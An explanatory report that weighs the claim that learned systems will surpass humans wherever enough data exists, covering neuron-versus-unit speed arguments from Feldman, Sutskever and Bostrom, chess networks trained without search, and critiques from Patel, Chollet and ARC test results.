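# Whether faster hardware lets learned systems surpass humans wherever enough training data exists

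## The claim and the terms it depends on

Some AI researchers believe that a learned system will surpass people at any task for which enough training data exists, because it can do the same kind of computation as a brain on faster hardware. By "learned system" they mean an artificial neural network, a program built from many simple numerical units that gets its behaviour from examples instead of hand-written rules. Training data are those examples, or any recorded experience that serves the same purpose. Language models, which read and write text, are the most familiar neural networks. Others play games, steer cars or predict the shapes of proteins.

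The claim starts from a difference in physical speed. A nerve impulse takes about a thousandth of a second, while a transistor, the electronic switch inside a computer chip, changes state in less than a billionth. Whether that difference carries over to whole tasks depends on what neurons and artificial neural networks each compute in a given time.

### Neurons, units and layers

A neuron is a cell that passes electrical signals to other cells. It receives signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses, many of which are on branching input fibres called dendrites. Each signal raises or lowers the voltage across the cell's membrane, which is about −70 millivolts at rest. If the inputs together raise it to roughly −55 millivolts, the neuron fires. The voltage rises sharply and falls back within about a millisecond, and this impulse, or spike, travels down the cell's output fibre to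 the next synapses. Many types of neuron fire between ten and a hundred times a second.

An artificial unit keeps only the outline of this. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, adds one more number (the bias) and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* gives the operation in one line:

h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

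Here the x's are the inputs, the w's the weights, b the bias, σ the activation function and h the output. Take a unit with inputs of 1 and 0.5, weights of 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1. The total is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7. One common activation function leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the unit's output is 0.7. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, or adjustable numbers. Writers often compare a parameter to a synapse.

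The comparison is loose because a real neuron does more than add up its inputs. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of research on dendrites, describes branches that generate their own spikes and so transform signals before they reach the cell body. A single branch of a human cortical neuron can compute "one or the other but not both", which classically takes more than one layer of artificial units. One neuron may therefore do the work of several artificial units, which any comparison of speeds has to allow for.

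Units are arranged in layers. All the units in a layer can compute at the same time, but a layer cannot start until the one before it has finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, the first layers of a network that processes images may detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

"Fast" has more than one meaning because some work happens in parallel and some in sequence. Serial speed is how many steps a system completes per second when each step needs the result of the one before. Throughput is the total work done per second, including work done in parallel. In an example from *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching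 side by side would find it only a little sooner than one. Latency, a third measure, is the delay between an input and the response to it, which is what matters when a car has to brake.

### How a network learns

A new network typically starts with random parameters, so its outputs are useless. Training improves them by reducing the loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts. Suppose the right answer for the unit above was 1 and it gave 0.7. If the loss is the square of the error, the loss is 0.09. Raising the first weight from 0.8 to 0.9 moves the output to 0.8 and cuts the loss to 0.04. A procedure called backpropagation calculates, for every parameter in the network, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The training program then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and goes on to the next examples.

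Language models first go through this process on a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The text is split into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. Tokens are on average somewhat shorter than English words, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) assumes a nominal 1.3 tokens per word. Given "The capital of France is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the text. If that token is "Paris", a model that gave it a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69, and one that gave it 90% has a loss of 0.11. People don't have to supply the correct answers, because the text already contains them.

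Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts instead of having it imitate given answers. For example, a model might write a hundred versions of a program that sorts lists. A verifier, a procedure that automatically checks whether an answer or outcome is right, runs each version on test lists, and training makes the successful versions more likely next time. Dwarkesh Patel notes in the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the model must already have some chance of finding a correct solution, or there is nothing to reward. In self-play, a system produces its own data by playing against copies of itself. Chess suits this method well because the rules determine who won.

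Training is of little use if the network succeeds only on the examples it has seen. Generalisation is performing well on cases that were not in the training data, as when a network trained to tell cats from dogs correctly sorts new photographs. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, calls this local generalisation, since the new photographs are of the same kind as the old ones. He separates it from broad generalisation, which a household robot would need to make a cup of coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. More photographs of cats will help the network recognise other cats, but it is much harder to say what examples would prepare the robot for an unfamiliar kitchen, let alone how many.

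Learners also differ in data efficiency (many sources say sample efficiency), which is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It depends partly on the learner's prior, which is what the learner brings to a task, whether innate or learned earlier, before seeing any data from that task. A pianist taking up the organ has a strong prior, so counting only the hours spent at the organ would overstate how efficiently the pianist learns.

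### Four premises

The claim that faster hardware plus enough data yields superhuman performance bundles together four premises:

1. Representation: a network can represent what a brain computes in the task, so that some setting of its parameters would do the job.
2. Learning: training on enough data finds such a setting.
3. Speed: silicon runs the resulting network faster than a brain does the same work.
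4. Payoff: running faster, or learning from more experience, yields better results and not just quicker ones.

Representation concerns only whether a good setting of the parameters exists, and one might exist that no training procedure would ever find. Ilya Sutskever, then a research scientist at Google, called representation the primary question in an interview with David Beyer (2015), *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries*, and inferred the answer for perception from how much slow neurons manage in a fraction of a second. The premise is stronger than the conclusion requires, since it would be enough for a network to represent some solution as good as the brain's. As Chollet points out, a machine can play chess by shortcuts that have nothing to do with human thought.

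The learning premise can fail in two ways. Training may stall at a high loss on the training examples, or it may reach a low loss on them but produce a network that fails to generalise, doing badly on new cases. The training loss alone would not reveal the second failure.

The speed premise concerns a whole computation, so the switching time of one transistor does not settle it. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, therefore assumes that a machine needs 1,000 sequential transistor operations to do the work of a single spike. At a billion operations per second, the machine would do the work of a million spikes per second. A fast neuron fires about a hundred times per second, so the ratio is 10,000. The supplement offers this figure as an illustration of what is physically possible, not as a measurement of a working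 system.

Payoff is the easiest premise to overlook in arguments from hardware. A system that misreads one X-ray in twenty will still misread one in twenty when it runs a thousand times faster. Speed improves quality only when the system can use the extra steps to improve its answer, such as by examining more chess moves before choosing one, or by checking a proof and repairing it. Similarly, extra experience helps only as long as it contains something the system has yet to learn.

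Which premises a person must accept depends on the conclusion. The premises about representation and learning are enough to conclude that a network can match people, and adding the speed premise implies that it can do so in less time. The conclusion that a network can get better results than people requires the payoff premise. It may not require the speed premise, since a network that had practised on more cases than anyone could meet in a lifetime might outperform people while working at a human pace.

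### Three senses of "surpass"

In the claim about data and hardware, "surpass" could mean producing work of the same quality sooner, producing better work, or producing work of the same quality at lower cost. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of a baker, who can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom's book similarly distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a human mind does but faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can carry out intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot.

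A system that translates contracts could surpass professional translators in speed, accuracy or price. It might deliver in ten seconds what takes a professional a day, with the same number of errors. It might make fewer errors than any professional, even if it took the whole day. Or it might match a professional's speed and accuracy and charge a hundredth of the fee. None of these achievements implies another. For example, a system can be fast but expensive if it needs a warehouse of chips to answer in time.

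Cost also has two parts, the price of training and the price of each use. Patel's essay explains that a developer might tolerate very wasteful training because it pays for the training once and can spread the expense over billions of sessions. A system could therefore be a far worse learner than a person and still do the work more cheaply. The claim also needs to specify which humans the system surpasses, because beating a typical adult, a trained professional and the best specialist alive are different accomplishments.

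### What counts as enough data

If "enough data" means whatever amount produces success, the claim is true by definition, and no result could count against it. If a network trained on a million examples does worse than people, a defender of the claim can reply that a million was not enough, and can give the same reply at any larger size. With this definition, the claim also would not help anyone predict which tasks machines will master.

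Chollet shows that a learner with hardly any power to generalise can satisfy this version. His example is a table that stores situations with the right action for each, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited examples, the table would master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough to the current one. In Chollet's terms, unlimited data lets an experimenter "buy" skill. If a lookup table can succeed this way, a neural network's success is no evidence that it resembles a brain, and the argument no longer depends on hardware speed.

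Unlimited data is also unattainable in practice, even for tiny images. A ten-by-ten grid of black or white pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Recording them all at a billion per second would take around 40 trillion years. Practical learning therefore depends on using a tiny fraction of the possible cases, and how small that fraction can be varies with the learner and the task.

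To make the claim testable, this report counts data as enough only if someone can specify the amount and obtain it before the result is known. "Every French–English translation the United Nations has published" meets this standard, but "as many translations as it takes" doesn't specify an amount in advance. Ten million games of chess self-play also meet it, since anyone with the rules and a computing budget can generate them. The thirty-year effects of a drug approved this year are easy to specify, but no one can obtain data on them for thirty years, however fast the computer.

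A scaling law can help specify how much data is enough. It is a fitted formula that relates a model's loss to its parameter count and amount of training data. Researchers can fit one to a series of small training runs, estimate how much data a larger model should need to reach a chosen loss, and then train that model to test the estimate. But the formula predicts loss, so forecasting skill at a task also requires knowing how loss relates to that skill.

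### Where the disagreement lies

People who accept the claim expect more data and faster hardware to carry learned systems past human performance, and think developers can make up for inefficient learning by supplying more of both. Others think that inefficiency sets the limit, and cite gaps between the amounts of data that people and models learn from. For example, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) gives figures of at most 30 to 40 million words heard by a child by age three and trillions in a language model's training text. A third position is the mathematical argument that a finite set of examples fits many different rules, so for some problems no obtainable amount of data is enough to identify the right one.

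The first two camps disagree largely about quantities: how much of the raw speed advantage remains in a complete task, how much less data people use once their priors are counted, and how far computing power can make up for missing data. The mathematical objection instead concerns whether the tasks people care about have enough structure for a learner to exploit. Fields with abundant data, such as board games, offer the most favourable test of the claim. In fields such as medicine, a single result can take years, so they test whether faster hardware helps when data arrives slowly.

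## The case that enough data and faster hardware suffice

People who hold that data and faster hardware are enough rely on two arguments, both of which start from the slowness of neurons. The first is that the brain recognises a face in so few steps that an artificial network with equally few steps should be able to do the same. The second is that a machine that does what a brain does will outperform it, because the machine's parts are millions of times faster. The two arguments often appear together, but the first supports only the premise that a network can represent the task, and the second assumes that someone has already built a network that works.

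### Feldman's 100 steps

Most AI programs of the early 1980s were long lists of instructions that a computer carried out one after another. Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, doubted that thought could work this way. In *Computational Constraints from Biology* (1984), he wrote that the most obvious constraint on any theory of the mind is the small number of sequential steps in intelligent activity.

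*Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks* (Feldman, Fanty and colleagues, 1987) compares how many steps people and AI programs need for the same tasks. People can name a picture, or decide whether a sound is an English noun, in about half a second. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs, so if each step takes five milliseconds, half a second allows a hundred steps in sequence. The best AI programs for such tasks at the time needed millions of steps and were far less general.

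For Feldman, this ruled out conventional computer programs as models of the brain. The brain had to do an enormous number of things at once, and its neurons could not pass each other complicated messages. Feldman (1986) estimated in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* that a neuron firing a hundred spikes per second transmits about five bits, enough for one letter of the alphabet. What a brain knows must therefore lie in its connections, which is why researchers called models of this kind "connectionist". The psychologist David Rumelhart also took up the constraint in *The Architecture of Mind*. He pointed out that an engineer could build an ordinary serial computer out of neuron-like parts, but it would need more than a hundred steps for all but the simplest tasks.

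The constraint rules out some explanations of intelligence but does not show how to build an intelligent machine. Feldman's group wanted to fill that gap by designing networks around the structure of each problem. They expected learning to improve a designed network, not to replace the design.

### Sutskever's ten layers

In his January 2015 guest post *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, Ilya Sutskever treated the slowness of neurons as a reason for optimism about training. A human neuron fires at most about 100 times per second, and people can recognise an object in 0.1 seconds, so a neuron can fire only about ten times during the task. If one round of firing corresponds to one layer of artificial units, a large network with ten layers can do anything a person can do in 0.1 seconds.

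Feldman counted a step as the time a neuron takes to respond, whereas Sutskever counts it as the gap between two spikes from the same neuron. A signal passing along a chain of neurons doesn't have to wait for any of them to fire twice, so there might be time for twenty steps in a tenth of a second instead of ten. Anatomy suggests a similar number, since a visual signal crosses roughly ten synapses between the eye and the brain regions that respond to whole objects. Either way, the number of steps is in the tens, far below the millions.

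Sutskever also argued that if even one person can do a complex task in a fraction of a second, some setting of a network's connections should do it too. The network can't need an impossibly large number of units, he reasoned, because the brain has a limited number of neurons. He added that layers of artificial units can do more than they appear to. A network with two hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) can sort a list of numbers. This surprised Sutskever, so he trained a small one to sort ten six-bit numbers and found it easy.

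If a good setting exists, finding it is "only a matter of getting the data and training it", Sutskever said in the interview with Beyer. He also estimated how much data that takes, using a 1984 theorem by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant. Under the theorem, a learner that chooses among N possible functions will do about as well on new cases as on its training cases once it has somewhat more than log N examples. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can take at most 2^(32 million) different forms. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 32 million, so the network should need about 32 million examples, or about 4 million if only four bits of each parameter matter.

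This version of the claim can be tested because it specifies the amount of data in advance. *Overview*, a set of University of Toronto lecture slides (Guerzhoy and Sutskever, 2016), states the claim less carefully, saying that "success is guaranteed" given a sufficiently big network, plenty of labelled examples and the money for hardware.

### Vision, 2012 to 2024

By about 2011, Sutskever had concluded that training a network of 10 or 15 layers on enough images would basically solve vision. The year before, his colleague James Martens had trained a ten-layer network from scratch, which showed that such networks could learn. Sutskever recalled in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ilya Sutskever* that his main remaining doubt was whether anyone had enough computing power. Alex Krizhevsky, a fellow student, removed that doubt by writing very fast code for graphics processors, chips that do many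 calculations in parallel.

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and their supervisor Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet competition, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their network, later known as AlexNet, had eight layers with adjustable weights and about 60 million parameters, and it learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. The team's entry averaged the predictions of several such networks. Allowed five guesses per photograph, it missed the correct category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Google soon bought the company the three had formed around the technology, as the National Academies' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026) recounts.

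AlexNet confirmed that a network of about the predicted depth could learn to recognize objects in photographs far better than earlier programs, but it did not match people. A trained human annotator missed about 5% of a sample of the same photographs, and networks did not get below that until 2015, when the deepest had 152 layers. The competition results fit two explanations. A neuron may do more than an artificial unit, so that ten neural steps need many more layers, or a ten-layer solution may exist that training has trouble finding.

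The estimate of how much data the network would need was much further off. For 60 million parameters, the 32-bit rule gives 1.9 billion examples, about 1,600 times as many photographs as AlexNet had. Even the four-bit version gives 240 million. Sutskever later told Fridman that the theory was very incomplete, since networks can generalise with fewer examples than parameters. The error favours the claim, because the network needed less data than estimated, but the theory clearly failed to predict how much data would be enough.

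In December 2024 Sutskever returned to the argument at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, which was honouring his 2014 paper on translation with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. He showed the old slide again and explained that if artificial neurons are similar enough to biological ones, and biological ones are slow, then a ten-layer network can do anything that even one person can do in a fraction of a second, because an engineer could in principle copy that person's connections into it. He said the slide specified ten layers because that was the depth researchers then knew how to train. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, a report on earlier talks, supports this account, noting that both he and Jeff Dean of Google had alluded to "recipes" for training ten-layer networks.

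In his 2024 talk, Sutskever kept the premise about representation but was more cautious about data. He said that people still learn better than networks do, and that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. By 2025 he was stressing that models generalise much worse than people.

### From slow neurons to superior machines

The speed argument uses the same slowness to support a bigger conclusion. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces Nick Bostrom's version from *Superintelligence* (2014). Neurons fire at most about 200 times per second (200 Hz), while a microprocessor of the time ran at about 2 billion cycles per second (2 GHz), ten million times as fast. Nerve fibres carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while optical links between processors carry them at the speed of light, 300 million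 metres per second.

Signal speed limits how large a thinking system can be if its parts must communicate quickly. Bostrom calculates that for a signal to travel between any two parts and back within ten milliseconds, a biological brain can be no larger than about 0.11 cubic metres, while an electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet. The biological limit is about eighty times the volume of a human brain, so the comparison shows how much larger machines could grow but doesn't explain what limits people now.

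Bostrom also accepts the hundred-step constraint, but he considers it a handicap. A brain that can take only about a hundred steps per second cannot quickly do a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. A calculation with a million such steps would take 83 minutes at 200 steps per second, but half a millisecond at 2 billion. Some useful algorithms are like this, and extra neurons would not speed them up.

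His argument therefore holds only if machines use steps that brains do not have. A copy of human vision running a million times faster would make the same mistakes, even though it would recognise a face in 100 nanoseconds instead of a tenth of a second.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar comparison between transistors and neurons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The illustrative ratio of 10,000 comes from their supplement *How smart could a superintelligence get?* and allows 1,000 transistor operations in sequence for each spike. The simplest imaginable electronic brain would record whether each neuron was firing and use fixed circuits to work out which would fire next. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that this machine would probably be too crude to do a brain's work, and that it could not learn, since its rules are built into the wiring. The 1,000 operations are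 for tracking how the strength of one spike changes along its route. They don't include deciding whether the neuron fires in the first place, though Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if that needed many more than a thousand operations in sequence.

Hinton expects machines to surpass people less because of their speed than because they can share what they learn. The abstract of his 2023 talk, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, contrasts analog and digital computers. An analog computer could use far less power by exploiting the quirks of its own hardware, as a brain does, but what it learned would work only on that hardware and would be lost with it. Digital computers use more energy, but any number of them can run exactly the same network. Thousands of copies can each train on different data and then share what they learned by averaging their weight changes.

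Identical copies of a neural network can read different books and share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. Suppose a weight starts at 0.80 in two copies. If one copy's book would raise it by 0.10 and the other's would lower it by 0.04, both copies apply the average change of +0.03 and move to 0.83. Each copy thus learns from a book it never read. In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton estimates that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their changes. People have to teach each other by explanation and imitation, which he calls slow and painful. He concludes that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

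This advantage depends on having identical copies, so it would remain even if silicon were no faster than neurons. But the copies must share a format, and Bostrom notes that the first computer emulations of individual human brains could not easily swap memories because they would lack one. Pooling also multiplies experience only when the copies have had different experiences. A thousand copies can read a thousand books in the time one copy takes to read one, but they can't learn the result of a year-long drug trial before the year is over. The number of books read doesn't measure how much each copy learns from a given book.

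### Does one neuron equal one unit?

The ten-layer argument assumes that one firing neuron is equivalent to one artificial unit. Sutskever acknowledged that this was a hypothesis, since real neurons might be much more or much less powerful than artificial ones. For example, a noisy brain might need many neurons to do what one precise unit does.

David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London quantified the first possibility in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021). They simulated one large neuron from a rat's cortex in detail, sent random signals to its synapses and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict its output from the same inputs, millisecond by millisecond. A network needed five to eight layers to match the cell closely. When they removed the simulated cell's NMDA receptors, which let a neuron's branches, or dendrites,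 do more than add up their inputs, one hidden layer was enough. Most of the complexity therefore came from the dendrites, in line with the research that Hu and colleagues review.

If each of ten neural steps needs five to eight layers, the ten-layer network becomes one of 50 to 80 layers, still well below the 152 layers of the deepest image networks in 2015. Even that range may be too high, because a network that reproduces everything a neuron does will include details that the brain may not use for the task. The estimate also comes from a simulated neuron, so it is only as good as the simulation's match to a living one. The number ten was therefore never certain, but the idea that a few dozen layers can cover what people do at a glance still holds.

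The result also bears on the part of the calculation that Yudkowsky and Soares set aside. A network that computes whether the neuron fires has about seven layers, and each unit adds up several thousand numbers. Adding them in pairs takes about twelve rounds, so with the multiplications, the network needs roughly a hundred arithmetic operations in sequence for each millisecond of the neuron's activity. A chip that did one such operation per nanosecond would finish in 100 nanoseconds, which again makes it 10,000 times faster than the cell. But this assumes separate circuits for every unit, and the network in the study had hundreds of units for one neuron. The complexity of neurons is therefore a much bigger problem for the amount of hardware an artificial brain would need than for its serial speed. Feldman's group noticed a related problem in 1987. Electronic parts switched a million times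 faster than neurons, but an element on a conventional chip rarely sent its output to even six others, and a neuron sends its output to thousands.

### Does being able to represent a solution mean being able to learn it?

A model's ability to express a solution does not generally mean that the solution can be learned from data. Guerzhoy and Sutskever give Python as a counterexample in their slides. A Python program can express any computation, but nobody had a learning algorithm that could find the program connecting a large set of inputs to their outputs. They claim that deep networks are both powerful enough to contain good solutions and simple enough to train.

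Sutskever himself found a problem that a small network can solve in principle but that he could not train one to solve. The parity problem asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network with 31 hidden units can represent the answer for 31 digits. The first unit switches on if the string has at least one 1, the second if it has at least two, and so on. The output adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. A string with three ones, for example, gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Sutskever managed to train networks on strings of 25 and 29 digits, but never 31.

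He was careful not to call the longer problem impossible. His explanation for the difficulty was that training seems to start with the most obvious correlations between input and output and build towards subtler ones. Parity has no obvious correlations, because changing any one digit always reverses the answer and a single digit gives no information about the answer. In a photograph, by contrast, a patch of green makes a frog slightly more likely, which gives training somewhere to start.

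There was also no mathematical guarantee that training would work. Finding the best settings for a network with only three hidden units is NP-hard for some sets of data, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. In a 2015 podcast transcribed in Interconnects' *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, Sutskever called the success of training an empirical fact that theory could not explain.

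Earlier evidence had suggested otherwise. In the early 2000s, researchers widely believed that nobody could train a network with ten hidden layers, and their experiments supported this belief. Sutskever attributes the failures to the size of the random starting weights. If each layer halves the signal, ten layers reduce it to about a thousandth, and the output hardly depends on the input. If each layer doubles it, the signal grows about a thousandfold and training becomes unstable. With starting weights between those extremes, the same simple training method worked.

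Both sides can cite that episode. A failure to train a network may reflect a mistake that someone later corrects, so it is weak evidence that a task is beyond learning. But nobody could have found the mistake using the argument from neurons. Sutskever conceded that nobody can tell in advance whether a deep network will solve a given problem, although success on a similar problem is a good sign. The inference from what a network can represent to what it can learn rests on past successes, and it is most reliable for tasks that resemble them.

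### Tasks that take longer than a glance

The ten-layer argument applies only to what people do in a fraction of a second. At 100 steps per second, an hour of thought could involve 360,000 sequential steps, and nobody trains a network with 360,000 separate layers. Sutskever recognized this limit. He told Beyer that a network's power comes from its sequential part, and he expected models that could run for more steps to do better.

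A language model can take more steps by reusing its layers. A model with 100 layers that writes 3,600 tokens, reading back what it has written each time, passes through 360,000 layers. Current models complete many tasks that take people hours, largely by writing out intermediate steps, but the few-steps argument did not predict this. Within a single token, the model can build on its own results for only 100 layers, and any longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the words it writes. Brains don't have this restriction, so the similarity between brains and models that made the original argument persuasive is weaker here.

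Longer tasks also change what "getting the data" means. A labelled photograph contains the whole problem and its answer, but the record of an engineer's working day usually contains the finished design and little of the reasoning behind it, including the ideas they tried and dropped. Engineers also learn during the day, so their brains change slightly as they work. These differences don't show that a learned system cannot do an engineer's work, but they do mean that the case for expecting success has to rest on results on long tasks, not on the speed of a neuron.

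### Chess without search

Chess is a direct test of how much a few steps can do, because for decades machines played it by taking an enormous number of steps. A conventional chess program tries out moves, replies and replies to those replies across millions of positions. Strong human players calculate too, but they also see good moves quickly. If the few-steps argument extends to chess, a network trained on enough examples should be able to play well without looking ahead.

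For *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024), Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected 10 million games from the website Lichess. They had Stockfish, a leading search program, spend a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning after each legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion examples. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Stockfish's estimates. It had 270 million parameters and only 16 layers. It rated every legal move and played the one with the highest rating.

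The network reached a rating of 2895 against people on Lichess in blitz chess, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. This is grandmaster level on the site's scale. It also solved most of 10,000 chess puzzles, including many hard ones. The result supports the few-steps argument in a domain where people had long thought search essential, and the amount of data was specified in advance.

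The network still depended on search, because training compressed the results of Stockfish's searches into its parameters. At a twentieth of a second each, the 15 billion estimates took the equivalent of 24 years of computing on a single processor. Data were plentiful because Stockfish, which is stronger than any human, could produce them on demand. Other chess programs have produced their own data through self-play. Few professions have a comparable program to label their examples.

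The network's results also showed the limits of a fixed number of steps. Its rating against other programs was only about 2300, and it remained weaker than Stockfish, which it imitated. In completely won positions it sometimes switched between equally good moves without finishing the game, so the team let Stockfish choose among the top moves then. The network received only the current position, so it could not detect when it was about to repeat an earlier position and allow a draw.

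Daniel Monroe and Philip Chalmers later reported in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) that a design better suited to the chessboard matched the DeepMind network with a thirtieth of the computation. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024), another DeepMind team, John Schultz and colleagues, added search back. Their model won more games when it looked ahead and reached grandmaster level while examining about as many positions per move as a human grandmaster does.

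## The case that inefficient learning sets the limit

Stockfish could label as many chess positions as the DeepMind team wanted, but most human work has no such source of examples. Critics therefore argue that a system that needs thousands of times as much data as a person will never get enough for many tasks, however fast its hardware is.

### Patel's argument from purchased data

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, set out this view in June 2026 in *The data black hole at the center of AI*. He treats data efficiency as one definition of intelligence and doubts that developers have made models much more data-efficient in recent years. He thinks models improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data on a wider range of tasks.

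Patel counts reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts, as another way of making data, because the developer uses computing power to produce attempts worth learning from. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas GRPO, a common training method, has the model try each problem hundreds or thousands of times. Developers also first need worked examples from people who can already do the task, to give the model some initial chance of success.

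To show how specific these examples are, Patel points to job listings at Mercor and Surge, two companies that recruit experts to produce training data. Some are for specialists who can turn old documents into polished Word files, others for lawyers to draft realistic securities filings. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. The companies that sell this work earn billions of dollars a year.

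Patel argues that a model still needs too much data for each further skill after it has finished pretraining, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn one more programming language. The head start that people get from evolution and childhood might excuse the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but in his view it doesn't explain the data needed afterward.

He also cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. A rival can collect a model's answers through its public interface and train on them, but can't see its design or training settings, so Patel infers that data drives progress. This is weak evidence, because the answers pass on a skill whether the first company got it from better data or a better design. The job listings are better evidence, but they show what companies buy, which may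 be more than models need. A developer might hire hundreds of experts because that is the quickest way to make a model reliable, even if fifty would eventually be enough.

### What Sutskever thinks is missing

Ilya Sutskever, who once said that success was only a matter of getting the data and training the network, now has a similar complaint. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He finds it hard to reconcile their high test scores with some of their failures. For example, a model asked to fix a bug can introduce a second one, then bring back the first when the programmer points out the second. Sutskever suspects that developers choose reinforcement-learning tasks with the published tests in mind, and that the training helps little with anything else.

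Sutskever compares two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever considers models a more extreme version of the first student, because developers gather every competition problem they can find and then generate variations to train on.

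Sutskever discusses value functions, which people may have and models mostly lack. A value function estimates how well a task is going before the result is known. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a grade, and it learns nothing until then. Emotions may serve as part of the value function in people. Sutskever recalls reading about a patient who lost all emotion after brain damage and could still solve puzzles, but took hours to choose a pair of socks.

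However, he doesn't expect a value function to close the gap. He says anything it makes possible can be done without it, only more slowly. By his account, poor generalisation is the deeper problem. He has ideas about the cause but declined to describe them, because companies no longer discuss such ideas freely.

Sutskever thinks a better method exists because people learn some very recent skills well. Evolution may have given people a strong prior for seeing and moving, which their ancestors did for hundreds of millions of years. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same, yet people learn both reliably from little data. He concludes that people may be better at learning in general than current models. Mathematics could still draw on much older abilities, such as reasoning about space and quantity, so his argument makes a better general method plausible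 but does not prove that one exists.

### Intelligence as efficient learning

This objection is older than today's language models. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2017), Brenden Lake and colleagues discussed a DeepMind network that learned to play Atari video games from pixels. On one game, Frostbite, the network practised for about 924 hours and scored less than a tenth of what a professional games tester scored after two hours of practice. Improved versions later came close to the tester's score, but only after hundreds of hours of practice.

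Lake's group then considered changing the goal. A person who knows Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a few points, but the network would have to train again for each goal. More practice had led to a high score, but not to an understanding of the game that the network could use for other goals. The group proposed that machines need what people use in such cases, including a grasp of objects, causes and other people's intentions.

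In a 2019 paper, François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking into account the learner's priors, its experience and how much generalisation the tasks demand. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is much more intelligent.

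ARC Prize, the foundation that runs his tests, applies the same idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), it defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Under this definition, an inefficient learner isn't AGI whatever it achieves, but the definition doesn't limit what the learner can do. For example, a system that needed a billion sentences to learn translation could still translate.

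### The ARC tests in 2026

Chollet designed his ARC tests so that developers could not give a system the necessary skill in advance. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no stated rules or goals, and people can solve all of them.

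Machines did badly at first and then improved very quickly. The best competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025. A year later Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. On ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored only 7.8% in July 2026, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous. ARC Prize and Faisal report far higher scores for later models, especially when the software around a model lets it keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

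| Model | Date of report | Standard setup | Earlier reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | not given |

On 96% of levels, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. A current model can therefore learn an unfamiliar game from as little experience as a person, at least when the game is small and responds immediately. This contradicts the claim that models fail whenever a task differs from their training data.

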